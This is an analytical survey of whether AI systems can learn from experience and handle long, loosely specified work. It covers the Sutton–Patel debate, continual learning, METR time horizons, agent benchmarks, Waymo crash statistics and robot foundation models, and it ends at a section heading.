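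Sutton also says that LLMs have no goal, because predicting the next token doesn't change anything in the world. He argues that without a goal, no answer is right or wrong, so what LLMs have learned can't count as knowledge. Patel objected that engineers now give LLMs goals through reinforcement learning, and that LLMs had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that a machine can calculate the consequences of a step in mathematics, but has to learn how the physical world behaves.

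His criticism fits a model that has only learned to predict text. It fits a coding agent less well, because the agent runs its programs during training and learns from whether they work. Silver and Sutton themselves mention this as progress. But an agent with frozen weights stops learning this way when training ends, and most of the consequences that matter to its users come later.

Patel's main reply was that imitation gives a model enough skill to get some answers right, and that it can then learn from experience. The arithmetic supports him. This kind of training needs at least one attempt that does better than the others, and an untrained network that picks at random from 50,000 tokens would write any particular ten-token sentence about once in 10⁴⁷ tries. AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because one side wins every game of Go, even when both play terribly, but a task like writing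 a letter to a landlord has no opponent and so no guaranteed winner.

The leading examples of learning from experience also started from human data. AlphaProof began with human proofs, and DeepSeek's reasoning model, which Silver and Sutton praise, began as an ordinary LLM. Hughes and colleagues add that LLMs have learned what people find interesting. This could help an open-ended system avoid obscure theorems and useless proteins.

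Patel also cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on hunting seals in the Arctic. A hunter has to find the seal, make the bait and prepare the meat without poisoning anybody. No one could work all this out alone, so young hunters first copy their elders and then make small improvements. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to the trial and error that people share with squirrels. He may be right to give imitation little weight if the aim is an AI that can live like a squirrel, but an AI meant to do accounts or medicine needs a great deal of what people have already worked out.

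Sutton relies on the record in "The Bitter Lesson" and doesn't claim that starting from human knowledge must fail. He speculates that researchers become too attached to the knowledge they have built in. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel argues that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other. In a transcript from the podcast, he compares pretraining data to fossil fuels, as Sutskever does, but adds that fossil fuels weren't a dead end. He expects LLMs to reach AGI first and then to build successors that learn as Sutton wants.

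By 2026 the two sides were closer. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". Javed, his former student, had no objection to any amount of pre-training as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. The two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning.

### The big world hypothesis

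Sutton and Javed base the need for lifelong learning on their big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains many other agents. An agent cannot store a complete model of the world, so it has to use approximations, and the best approximation depends on where the agent is.

A waiter who can remember the usual orders of only 20 people in a town of 10,000 does best by remembering the 20 who come in most often. When the students leave in June and the tourists arrive, he has to forget some orders and learn others. A waiter with twice the memory would do better, but he would also have to keep learning.

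The hypothesis also supports Ding and Wang's objection to training in simulators. Sutton says a simulator leaves out details such as the wear in a particular robot's motors and the thoughts of the investor he is talking to. The interviewer said that some driverless-car companies train mainly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers keep comparing the simulator with real roads and correcting it. He wants the agent to learn its own model of the world and make those corrections itself.

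Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, put the idea into mathematics. They treat an agent as a finite part of an unlimited environment that runs like a computer. They then score the agent on what they call interactivity:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

K(future) is the length of the shortest program that would produce everything the agent will observe and do over some period. K(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that would produce the same output when given a record of the agent's past. The score is high when the agent's behaviour is complicated but follows from its experience, much as an open-ended system is novel but learnable.

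No program can calculate K in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues use prediction errors instead. They define an agent's interactivity as the errors it would make if it stopped learning now, minus the errors it makes if it continues. If these are 9 and 4, its interactivity is 5. They prove that an agent that stops learning can't achieve the highest possible interactivity. This follows almost directly from the definition, because such an agent makes the same errors in both cases and its interactivity is zero. The proof doesn't show that the agent would be bad at running a household.

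Their experiment is a more useful warning. They gave each network only its own previous actions as input, and it had to keep producing behaviour that was new but learnable. Deep linear networks, which can only add and rescale their inputs, kept this up, and larger ones did better. Networks with ReLU, a common nonlinear function, collapsed. LLMs are also nonlinear, but they are so different from these small networks that the result may not carry over.

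If the hypothesis is right, an agent has to keep adapting, but not necessarily by changing its weights. Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that an agent may adapt by any means, including through its context. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games this way, by keeping notes and writing programs. In many jobs, an agent may be able to adapt well enough by keeping simple notes, such as one that a client hates phone calls.

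Javed agrees that context helps but thinks that some learning requires changing the model's weights. He gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to do it by watching their feet. It is hard to imagine them learning this from a note. It is an open question how much of office work is more like learning to walk than like remembering a client's preferences. Experiments would settle this better than arguments about the size of the world.

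### Continual learning in 2026

Continual learning means a system keeps learning from its experience while people use it. In 2026, Sutton and Javed said the popular LLM assistants still didn't do this by updating their weights. Javed knew of exceptions at Cursor, which makes a code editor. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from many users of its autocomplete model and then updates the model in one large batch. This works for a product with a huge number of users who want similar things, but it doesn't help a user who wants to teach her own copy something nobody else needs.

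Updating a model after every example usually causes catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys what the model already knew. A network with two weights is enough to show how. Its output is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and it starts with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0. It has learned that the inputs 1 and 0 should give 2. Now it has to learn that the inputs 1 and 1 should give 5. At the moment they give 2, so the output is 3 too low. Both inputs are 1, so ordinary training raises both weights equally, to 3.5 and 1.5. The new answer is right, but the old inputs now give 3.5 instead of 2.

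Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Part of his cure is to give each weight its own step size, which controls how far the weight moves, and to have the network learn the step sizes too. If w₁ hardly moves and w₂ moves freely, the weights end up at about 2 and 3, and both answers are right. The difficulty is finding which weights to protect in a network with billions of them.

Networks can also lose the ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Sutton thinks training gradually uses up the variety that a network's random starting weights provide. His group's method, continual backprop, published in *Nature* in 2024, keeps adding units with random weights, and ordinary training then makes use of the helpful ones.

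Sutton and Javed hope to combine these methods over the next couple of years, but they haven't shown that the combination works in a model the size of a leading LLM. Javed doubts that engineers can add it to an existing model, because the network needs to learn how to learn from the start of training. Oak Lab would therefore have to train a new foundation model and convince investors that this is worthwhile. Silver may be attempting something similar. *Era of Experience* (2026), a post on a personal website, says that he has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence and that its first funding round was reportedly around $1 billion.

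Even if the methods work, developers have a practical reason to keep freezing weights. They can test a frozen model once and expect the results to hold for every copy. If each copy learns from its own customers, one that passed its tests in March may behave differently by June because somebody taught it a bad habit or it drew the wrong lesson from an accident. Sutton says that engineers now keep an LLM's knowledge correct by checking it and then freezing it, and that a mind that keeps learning needs another way to stay coherent. He describes finding one as Oak Lab's biggest ambition.

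## How well do AI agents do long, loosely specified computer work?

An agent with frozen weights can still do a long day's work if it keeps notes, runs programs and recovers from its mistakes. METR, a non-profit research group, measures such agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. If a model's 50% horizon is two hours, METR expects it to complete about half of the tasks in METR's collection that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually works several times faster than the person.

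### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (2026) uses 228 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. One is to write software that matches payments arriving from different time zones in different currencies, without processing any twice. The instructions are 3,000 words long. Human experts took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes on it, according to Marcus in *The latest AI scaling graph*.

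For most tasks, METR pays people with about five years' experience to try them, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An agent then gets six tries at every task. A program marks each try, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating. The last step, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, is to fit a curve to the results. It can be written as

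p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent completes 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | METR's range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
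| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours | too wide to be useful |

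The figures up to Opus 4.5 date from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a calculation error that had inflated the values for recent models by up to 20%. Even so, the horizon grew more than 200-fold in about three years. It has doubled every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024.

The ranges are wide because the method needs tasks the model can't do. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few left to set an upper limit. Only 31 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

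In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Using figures from The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

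But a 50% success rate is a low bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% horizon doesn't measure reliability, and that better tools and harnesses probably account for much of the recent gain. He is right about reliability. An office that gave an agent twenty week-long jobs would get about ten back wrong or unfinished, and someone would have to identify them. The objection about tools matters less here than in the argument over whether scaling alone is enough, since an office can use the tools too.

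### Do small mistakes ruin long tasks?

LeCun, who favors a different approach to AI, has long argued that errors compound over a long task, as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. If any mistake spoils the result, a model that errs on 1% of steps will complete a 1,000-step task correctly about 0.004% of the time.

The usual reply is that most mistakes don't spoil the result. A programmer who mistypes a name gets an error message and fixes the typo. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten, it completes 1,000 steps 37% of the time. If it fixes 99 out of 100, it completes them 90% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) attributes the growth in horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes.

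Claude Opus 4.5 makes a good test case. METR first put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and its 80% horizon at just 27 minutes, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Suppose the agent had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of work. Its chance of finishing a task of t minutes would then be 0.5^(t/289), which equals 80% when

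t = 289 × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 93 minutes

If Opus 4.5's failure rate were constant over the length of a task, its 50% success at 289 minutes would imply 80% success at about 93 minutes. The measured figure is 27 minutes, less than a third of that. Conversely, a constant failure rate that gives 80% success at 27 minutes gives only 9% at 289 minutes. Opus 4.5 therefore did worse on short tasks than the compounding argument predicts from its results on long ones.

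This doesn't prove that the agent was fixing its mistakes, because tasks also differ in kind. A model that always did half the tasks of every length and never did the other half would score 50% on long and short tasks alike. GPT-5's results partly fit this pattern. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that failed at random would have had mixed results on nearly all of them. An office can therefore learn which jobs its agent handles well, but rerunning the agent on the others won't help much.

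The data are also too noisy to rule out a constant failure rate. METR's range for that first estimate of Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 110 to 1,268 minutes. At a constant rate, a 50% horizon of 110 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far from the estimated 27. Mythos Preview fits a constant rate fairly well. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its 80% horizon as four hours, and a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply about five.

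LeCun's argument explains why long tasks are hard for any given model, but it doesn't establish that later models will stay bad at them. Even if errors do compound at a constant rate, halving that rate doubles the length of task a model can complete with the same chance of success. GPT-4 had an even chance of failing within three and a half minutes' worth of work, and Mythos Preview reaches that point only after 16 hours or more.

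METR's results apply to some kinds of work better than others. An agent seldom fails METR's tasks because of a single mistake, since it can break its program ten times as long as it fixes it before the end. Other mistakes can't be undone, such as those in an email that has already been sent. If an agent emails 50 customers a day and writes something embarrassing to 1% of them, it will get through a day without embarrassment only about 60% of the time.

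### Tidy tasks and messy ones

METR itself lists five differences between its tasks and real ones, as Witkin acknowledges in *Against the METR graph*. One is that mistakes in its tasks have minor consequences. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for judgments of value. No task involves working with or against another agent, and few require careful use of a limited resource. Witkin concludes that people can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace office workers.

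According to Lee, real work often depends on other people, its goals can change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether it went well. For example, while someone is organising an office move, the landlord may change the date, two departments may want the same room, and the director may ask for "somewhere nice for visitors".

METR's contractors also start with no knowledge of the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, rather than what someone who has worked on the software for years could do.

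METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their results fell substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of only running automatic tests. A colleague might refuse to accept code that passes every test. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to self-driving and to using a computer through its ordinary programs. Horizons grew at similar rates in other fields but from different starting points, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all the work that people pay for. An agent that can do week-long programming jobs might manage only hour-long jobs in another field. Witkin's conclusion is therefore too strong, since the chart shows a trend that also appears elsewhere, but nobody can tell from the chart how long a job an agent can do in an accounts department.

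Tests built from messier work give much lower scores. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. When it came out in October 2025, the best agent produced work a client would have accepted on only 2.5% of them. The models in that first round are now a year old. OSWorld 2.0, a test of work on an ordinary computer desktop, had a full completion rate of 20.6% when it came out in June 2026.

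In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a benchmark that covers eleven fields and normally allows a model eight hours per task. In one task, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the relevant facts in roughly 2,000 files. The best model passed 12% of the work overall, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. Safety filters lowered some models' scores in biology, security and alignment, but they don't explain the zeros in finance. Pass rates also don't show how much of a failed task the model got right. A junior analyst who read 1,990 of the files but missed the one with the pension debt would fail too, though her notes might save a colleague several days.

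ShellBench gives agents personal errands in an environment full of emails, calendars, receipts, chats, out-of-date information and phishing attempts. Leading agents failed more than a third of their attempts, according to *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* (UA.News, citing TechCrunch). They overlooked the need to pick a child up from school in 79.5% of cases and recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3%.

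GPT-6 Astra did best, but it succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks. The same model worked out the rules of unfamiliar games on ARC-AGI-3, where everything that mattered was on a small grid and it could experiment until it understood them. In ShellBench, the agent has to realise that a calendar entry about school affects its current task, though nothing on the screen indicates this. This is an everyday form of the frame problem, and an agent that misses the connection leaves a child waiting at the school gate.

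The harness also affected the results. Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in one harness and lost to it in another. One of Meta's models scored 56% in the first and 38.1% in the second. Setting up the harness software well can therefore make an agent noticeably better at these errands, although the choice of model generally mattered more.

These scores can't be compared directly because the tests differ in how long the tasks are, how strictly they are marked and how much they were designed to expose weaknesses. On all of them, agents do much worse when they have to find out for themselves what a job involves. Still, a success rate of nearly two thirds on ShellBench shows that agents can do some of this work.

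### What agents do inside AI companies

Even messy benchmarks are prepared tests, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures on the company's own researchers' work. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of agents working alone rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months.

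A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours puts the 50% horizon at roughly two or three hours, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon in real use is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He says that predictions based on METR's chart are 41 times too high for Google and 33 times too high for OpenAI. He also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than predicted.

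Part of the gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. Naam cites an estimate that someone who knows a project can be up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher two and a half hours might then take a newcomer 25 hours, which brings the two 50% figures much closer together. A larger gap probably remains at 80%. His multiples also compare real work with projections rather than measurements. OpenAI's 16 minutes is one-fifteenth of the four hours METR measured for Mythos Preview, though the models differ.

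Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks from researchers and for faulty tools. That is fair for measuring the model's capability. But ambiguous requests are a normal part of work, so the adjustment removes some of the difficulty an employer would face.

Agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still struggle with planning experiments and with research judgment, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. The 25% for code is surprising if agents are supposed to be best at programming. Code for a huge live system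 may depend on many facts that no test covers, but the percentages alone don't show whether this explains the result.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on whole research projects, giving them the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents handled all the engineering well, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases make a very small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may judge other attempts at it harshly.

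In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Agents can also do poorly when success is easy to measure. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared the cost of further speedups by people and by agents. People worked about 16 hours for each further 1% of speed, which comes to roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run, starting from a record set in March 2026. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while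 the apparent gains of two older models were random noise.

METR then calculated an expenditure horizon for each model, the budget at which a person and the agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so even the best agent soon ran out of cheap improvements. Further progress depended on new ideas, and the two volunteers METR interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. The comparison is rough because METR calls its estimate of human costs very uncertain.

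Agents can contribute a lot to open-ended work when people direct them. After an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remained in control and mostly used the models as research assistants. The researchers still decided what to try and whether it had worked, the two tasks at which agents in the other studies had fallen short.

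### Why agents could port Bun

Some very large jobs need hardly any such decisions. In July 2026 AI agents ported Bun, a program that developers use to run JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. This was a real project, far bigger than a typical benchmark task. So neither the length of a job nor the complexity of real software is enough on its own to make agents fail.

But a port is unusually easy to check. The old program determines what the new one should do, so developers can run the same tests on both and compare the results. If nobody knows what should happen when a user opens a damaged file, the agent can open one in the old version and see. Rust's compiler, which turns the code into something a computer can run, also rejects code with many common memory mistakes before the new version starts. An agent can make thousands of errors and still finish because it finds out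 about most of them within minutes, so LeCun's argument applies least to this kind of work.

The tests can't cover everything. A port might pass them all and still be hard for people to maintain, or fail in a situation that nobody thought to test. But the existing program gave the agents a nearly complete definition of what counted as finished, which neither the office manager nor the authors in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could supply. If the request had been to make Bun more pleasant to use, the agents would have had no old version to compare with, and two developers might have disagreed about every change.

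In 2026 agents also acted effectively on real systems outside their intended tests, which is evidence that they can be competent even where people have not arranged such checks.

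## Do robots and driverless cars work in places nobody prepared for them?

A robot that breaks a vase can't undo the mistake, whereas a coding agent that breaks a program can go back to the last working version. Rare events also matter in physical work. Suppose an odd event, such as a mattress sliding off a van, happens once in every million miles of driving. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter it about once in 83 years, while a fleet that drives 270 million miles would encounter it about 270 times. A car that can handle only ordinary traffic would therefore do well on almost every trip and still cause accidents.

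Training data for robots is also expensive, because companies have to record it themselves. LLMs could learn from existing text, but nobody had recorded physical details such as how hard to pull on a sticking drawer. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, the company Generalist AI reports more than 270,000 hours of real-world data on handling objects, which is about 31 years of non-stop work.

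### How Waymo prepares a city

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Its cars drive within an operational design domain, the set of conditions that a driving system's makers designed it for and, in some places, regulators have approved. These conditions include roads, weather, speed and time of day. A domain might include city streets at up to 45 mph in rain but exclude mountain roads and snow. If conditions fall outside the domain during a trip, the car should stop somewhere safe.

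Waymo maps the streets before it offers rides there. The map records lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights, so the car can work out exactly where it is and concentrate on whatever moves or has changed. Hindustan Times' *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4 new US cities* reports that Waymo's preparations for Denver took several months and included mapping roads, training the driving system and building local teams. Employees took the first rides, in a few neighbourhoods.

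People also help from a distance. If a car stops behind a van and can't tell whether the van is parked, it can send a question to a remote assistant, who looks through the car's cameras and answers or suggests a route. The software still does the driving. This works as long as few cars need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sent so many requests for confirmation that the answers came late, and cars blocked junctions while they waited.

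Chen advises companies to close a domain before they automate it. Waymo partly closes its domain with maps and boundaries, but it can't control other drivers, cyclists or the power supply.

### What the crash figures compare

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo publishes how much lower its crash rate is than that of human drivers, both as a percentage and as a number of crashes. The approximate counts below are calculated from those two figures.

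| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The human figures come from police reports and mileage estimates for the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% go unreported. Without that correction, the expected number of injury crashes for human drivers would be about 696, and Waymo's cars would still have had about 74% fewer. Waymo has a stake in the result, but it must report its crashes to the federal regulator, it publishes the data, and its methods have passed peer review.

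Waymo can't adjust these figures for the time of day, because it has no data on human mileage by hour. Quartz (2026) therefore goes too far in describing an earlier version of them as a comparison with people driving identical routes during the same timeframe. The human drivers also include people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and many had old cars. The figures show that Waymo's cars crash less than the drivers now on those streets, but not that they crash less than a sober, attentive person in a new car.

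Waymo's figures are even weaker evidence about deaths, which the company combines with serious injuries. Americans have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death, and Waymo has only recently driven that many miles in total.

Waymo's cars do best at junctions, where they had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 169. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so the 88 may include many in which a person drove into a Waymo.

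### A larger closed environment or a general driver?

Waymo expanded quickly in 2026. In February it went from six metropolitan areas to ten and was already providing over 400,000 trips a week (WLRN, *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets*, 2026). In September, Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought it to 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). In late October it announced nearly 250 more square miles in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area within a week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). Launches in London and Munich should follow (RTTNews, *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa*, 2026).

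The crash figures cover 271.3 million miles, all in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They don't cover this expansion or driving in snow. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) said that its cars could handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that the company was working on snow. Waymo designed its new minivan, the Ojai, partly for snow and chose Denver partly to test it.

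The best evidence that the system is becoming general comes from comparing the five older areas.

| Area | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 |

Human drivers have three times as many injury crashes in Atlanta as in Phoenix, but Waymo's rate was only slightly higher in Atlanta. A system that had learned only the habits of Phoenix traffic should have done much worse there. Waymo's Atlanta rate is based on about seven crashes, so it could easily change, but the five figures together suggest that the driving skill carries over to a new city once Waymo has prepared it.

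Preparation doesn't cover everything that can happen on a mapped street. Some of Waymo's cars have driven into floodwater. During the Fourth of July celebrations in San Francisco, several sat in traffic until their batteries ran out, and another headed towards fireworks.

A Waymo car handles a setting far more open than a Go board, because nobody can list what the people around it will do. But Waymo hasn't published results from a town that it didn't map and where no remote staff were available, so it hasn't shown that the car needs no preparation. It would also help to know how much work each new city takes. If that amount keeps falling, preparation could come to resemble a human driver's use of a satnav. Adding eight cities by September may mean that each city takes less work, or only that Waymo hired more people to do the mapping.

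### How robots learn housework

Unlike a driverless taxi, which does one job in many places, a household robot has to do many jobs. Several companies are therefore building robot foundation models, which are large networks trained on many tasks and often on several kinds of robot. To make a common type, the vision-language-action model, engineers take a model already trained on pictures and text from the web and train it to output movements as well.

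In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) describe one such model from the company Physical Intelligence. People steered robots through household jobs while the robots recorded camera images and their arm movements, and the model learned to imitate the movements. The most relevant recordings, about 400 hours from two-armed wheeled robots in roughly 100 homes, made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from arms fixed in place in other homes, from laboratory robots and from the web. A second stage concentrated on housework and added examples in which a person talked the robot through a job.

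In use, the model first writes down the next step and then chooses the movements:

p(step, movement | image, command) = p(step | image, command) × p(movement | image, step)

Given the command "clean the kitchen" and a view of the worktop, the model might output the step "pick up the plate". It then produces 50 small movements, enough for one second, based on that step and not directly on the command. If someone says the plates were her grandmother's and the next step is still "pick up the plate", her warning has no effect on the movements.

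### Tests in unfamiliar homes

Black and colleagues tested π0.5, a model that controls robots, in three real homes that were not in its training data. It had ten tries at each job: putting dishes in the sink, an item in a drawer or clothes in a laundry basket. It consistently made good progress, but the scores measure partial success. With four dishes, the robot gets one point for picking up each dish and another for putting it in the sink, so a robot that picks up all four but drops two on the floor scores six out of eight, or 75%. The jobs were also in the training data, so only the homes and objects were new.

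In another test, the robot had to move one named object out of five in an unfamiliar kitchen. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), a company post, reports a success rate of 83% for familiar kinds of object and 94% for unfamiliar ones, such as a funnel or a pill bottle. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the unfamiliar objects only had to go in a drawer, while some of the familiar ones had to go in a sink. Success with unfamiliar objects fell from 94% to 74% when the web data was left out of training, and to 31% when the data from fixed arms in other homes was left out instead.

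The team also varied the number of places in the training data from 3 to 104. In mock homes built for testing, the version trained in 104 places did about as well as one that had also trained in those mock homes. So for these simple jobs, training in the customer's own house would have added little.

*Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) reports a July 2026 test of the same model, π0.5, with five tries at each of several tasks. The model succeeded in 19 of 20 tries when the command named the object to move, and in none of 20 when it had to work out which object was meant. For example, it put an aubergine on a plate in four of five tries when the command named the aubergine, but in none when the request was for something that goes in ratatouille. The team's own system, Pigey, succeeded every time with both kinds of command. The team had reason to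 pick tasks that favoured Pigey, and 20 successes out of 20 show with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is above 86%.

Physical Intelligence's next advance was larger. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained their model on bad recordings as well as good ones, and labelled each with its speed, its quality from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When they run the model, they ask it for quality 5 and no mistakes. Adding worse recordings could make the model worse at folding laundry if they were unlabelled, but with the labels it kept improving.

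The model followed most instructions correctly in four kitchens and two bedrooms that it had never seen. It also succeeded 80% of the time at folding shirts with a type of robot for which nobody had collected laundry data. Ten expert operators, also folding shirts with that robot for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time.

The robot still needed help with longer new jobs. Asking it to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer wouldn't have worked, but a person could talk it through the steps, and the team could then use those instructions to train it to do the job alone. Ai and colleagues say success rates are often above 90% on familiar tasks and 60% to 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. They also admit that they can't always tell which tasks are new, because there is so much training data.

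These are impressive results for research, but a robot that succeeds 70% of the time and tries ten new jobs a day leaves about three for somebody else to finish or clean up. Unlike Waymo's cars, it hasn't yet been shown to work unsupervised for months among the public.

### Does more robot data help predictably?

Robotics researchers have found scaling laws like those for text. *Physical AI* cites a meta-analysis of 327 papers in which performance generally improved as a power law in data, model size and computation. Generalist AI reports that models with about a billion parameters stopped improving as it added data, while those with seven billion or more kept improving.

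Video of people may reduce the need for robot data. In *EgoScale* (2026), each doubling of the hours of first-person human video lowered the error in predicting people's movements by about the same amount, and robots did better after further training. In *UniWAM* (2026), more robot data improved results on unfamiliar cases, but adding human video worsened them when the data set was small.

It is less clear how well prediction error forecasts success at actual jobs. The two improved together in both of those studies, but *Physical AI* concludes that nobody has established a dependable link. Researchers usually estimate success from tens or hundreds of tries. A robot that succeeds in 16 of 20 tries has a measured success rate of 80%, but its true rate could plausibly be between 56% and 94%. Many curves relating prediction error to success would fit measurements that uncertain.

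*The Curse of Precision* (2026) measured success directly on three tasks, including putting a peg in a hole, and found that the failure rate fell as a power law with more demonstrations. The number needed, N, also depended on the error that the task allows, P:

log N = a + b / (P − c)

The constant c is a limit of the robot system itself. Suppose c is 1 mm and reducing the allowed error from 5 mm to 3 mm takes ten times as much data. Reducing it from 3 mm to 2 mm takes another hundred times as much, and no amount of data gets it to 1 mm. More practice with the same system wouldn't lower the limit, but better hardware might.

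Researchers have shown scaling laws for robots' prediction errors and for success at a few narrow tasks, but not for running a household. We therefore don't know how fast household failures would fall with more data, and that rate greatly affects how much data is needed. If failures halved with every tenfold increase in data, reducing them from 30% to 0.1% would take over 100 million times as much. *Teach and Grow* (2026) adds that the existing laws mostly describe training before a robot starts work, not learning new skills on the job.

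### LeCun's case for abstract world models

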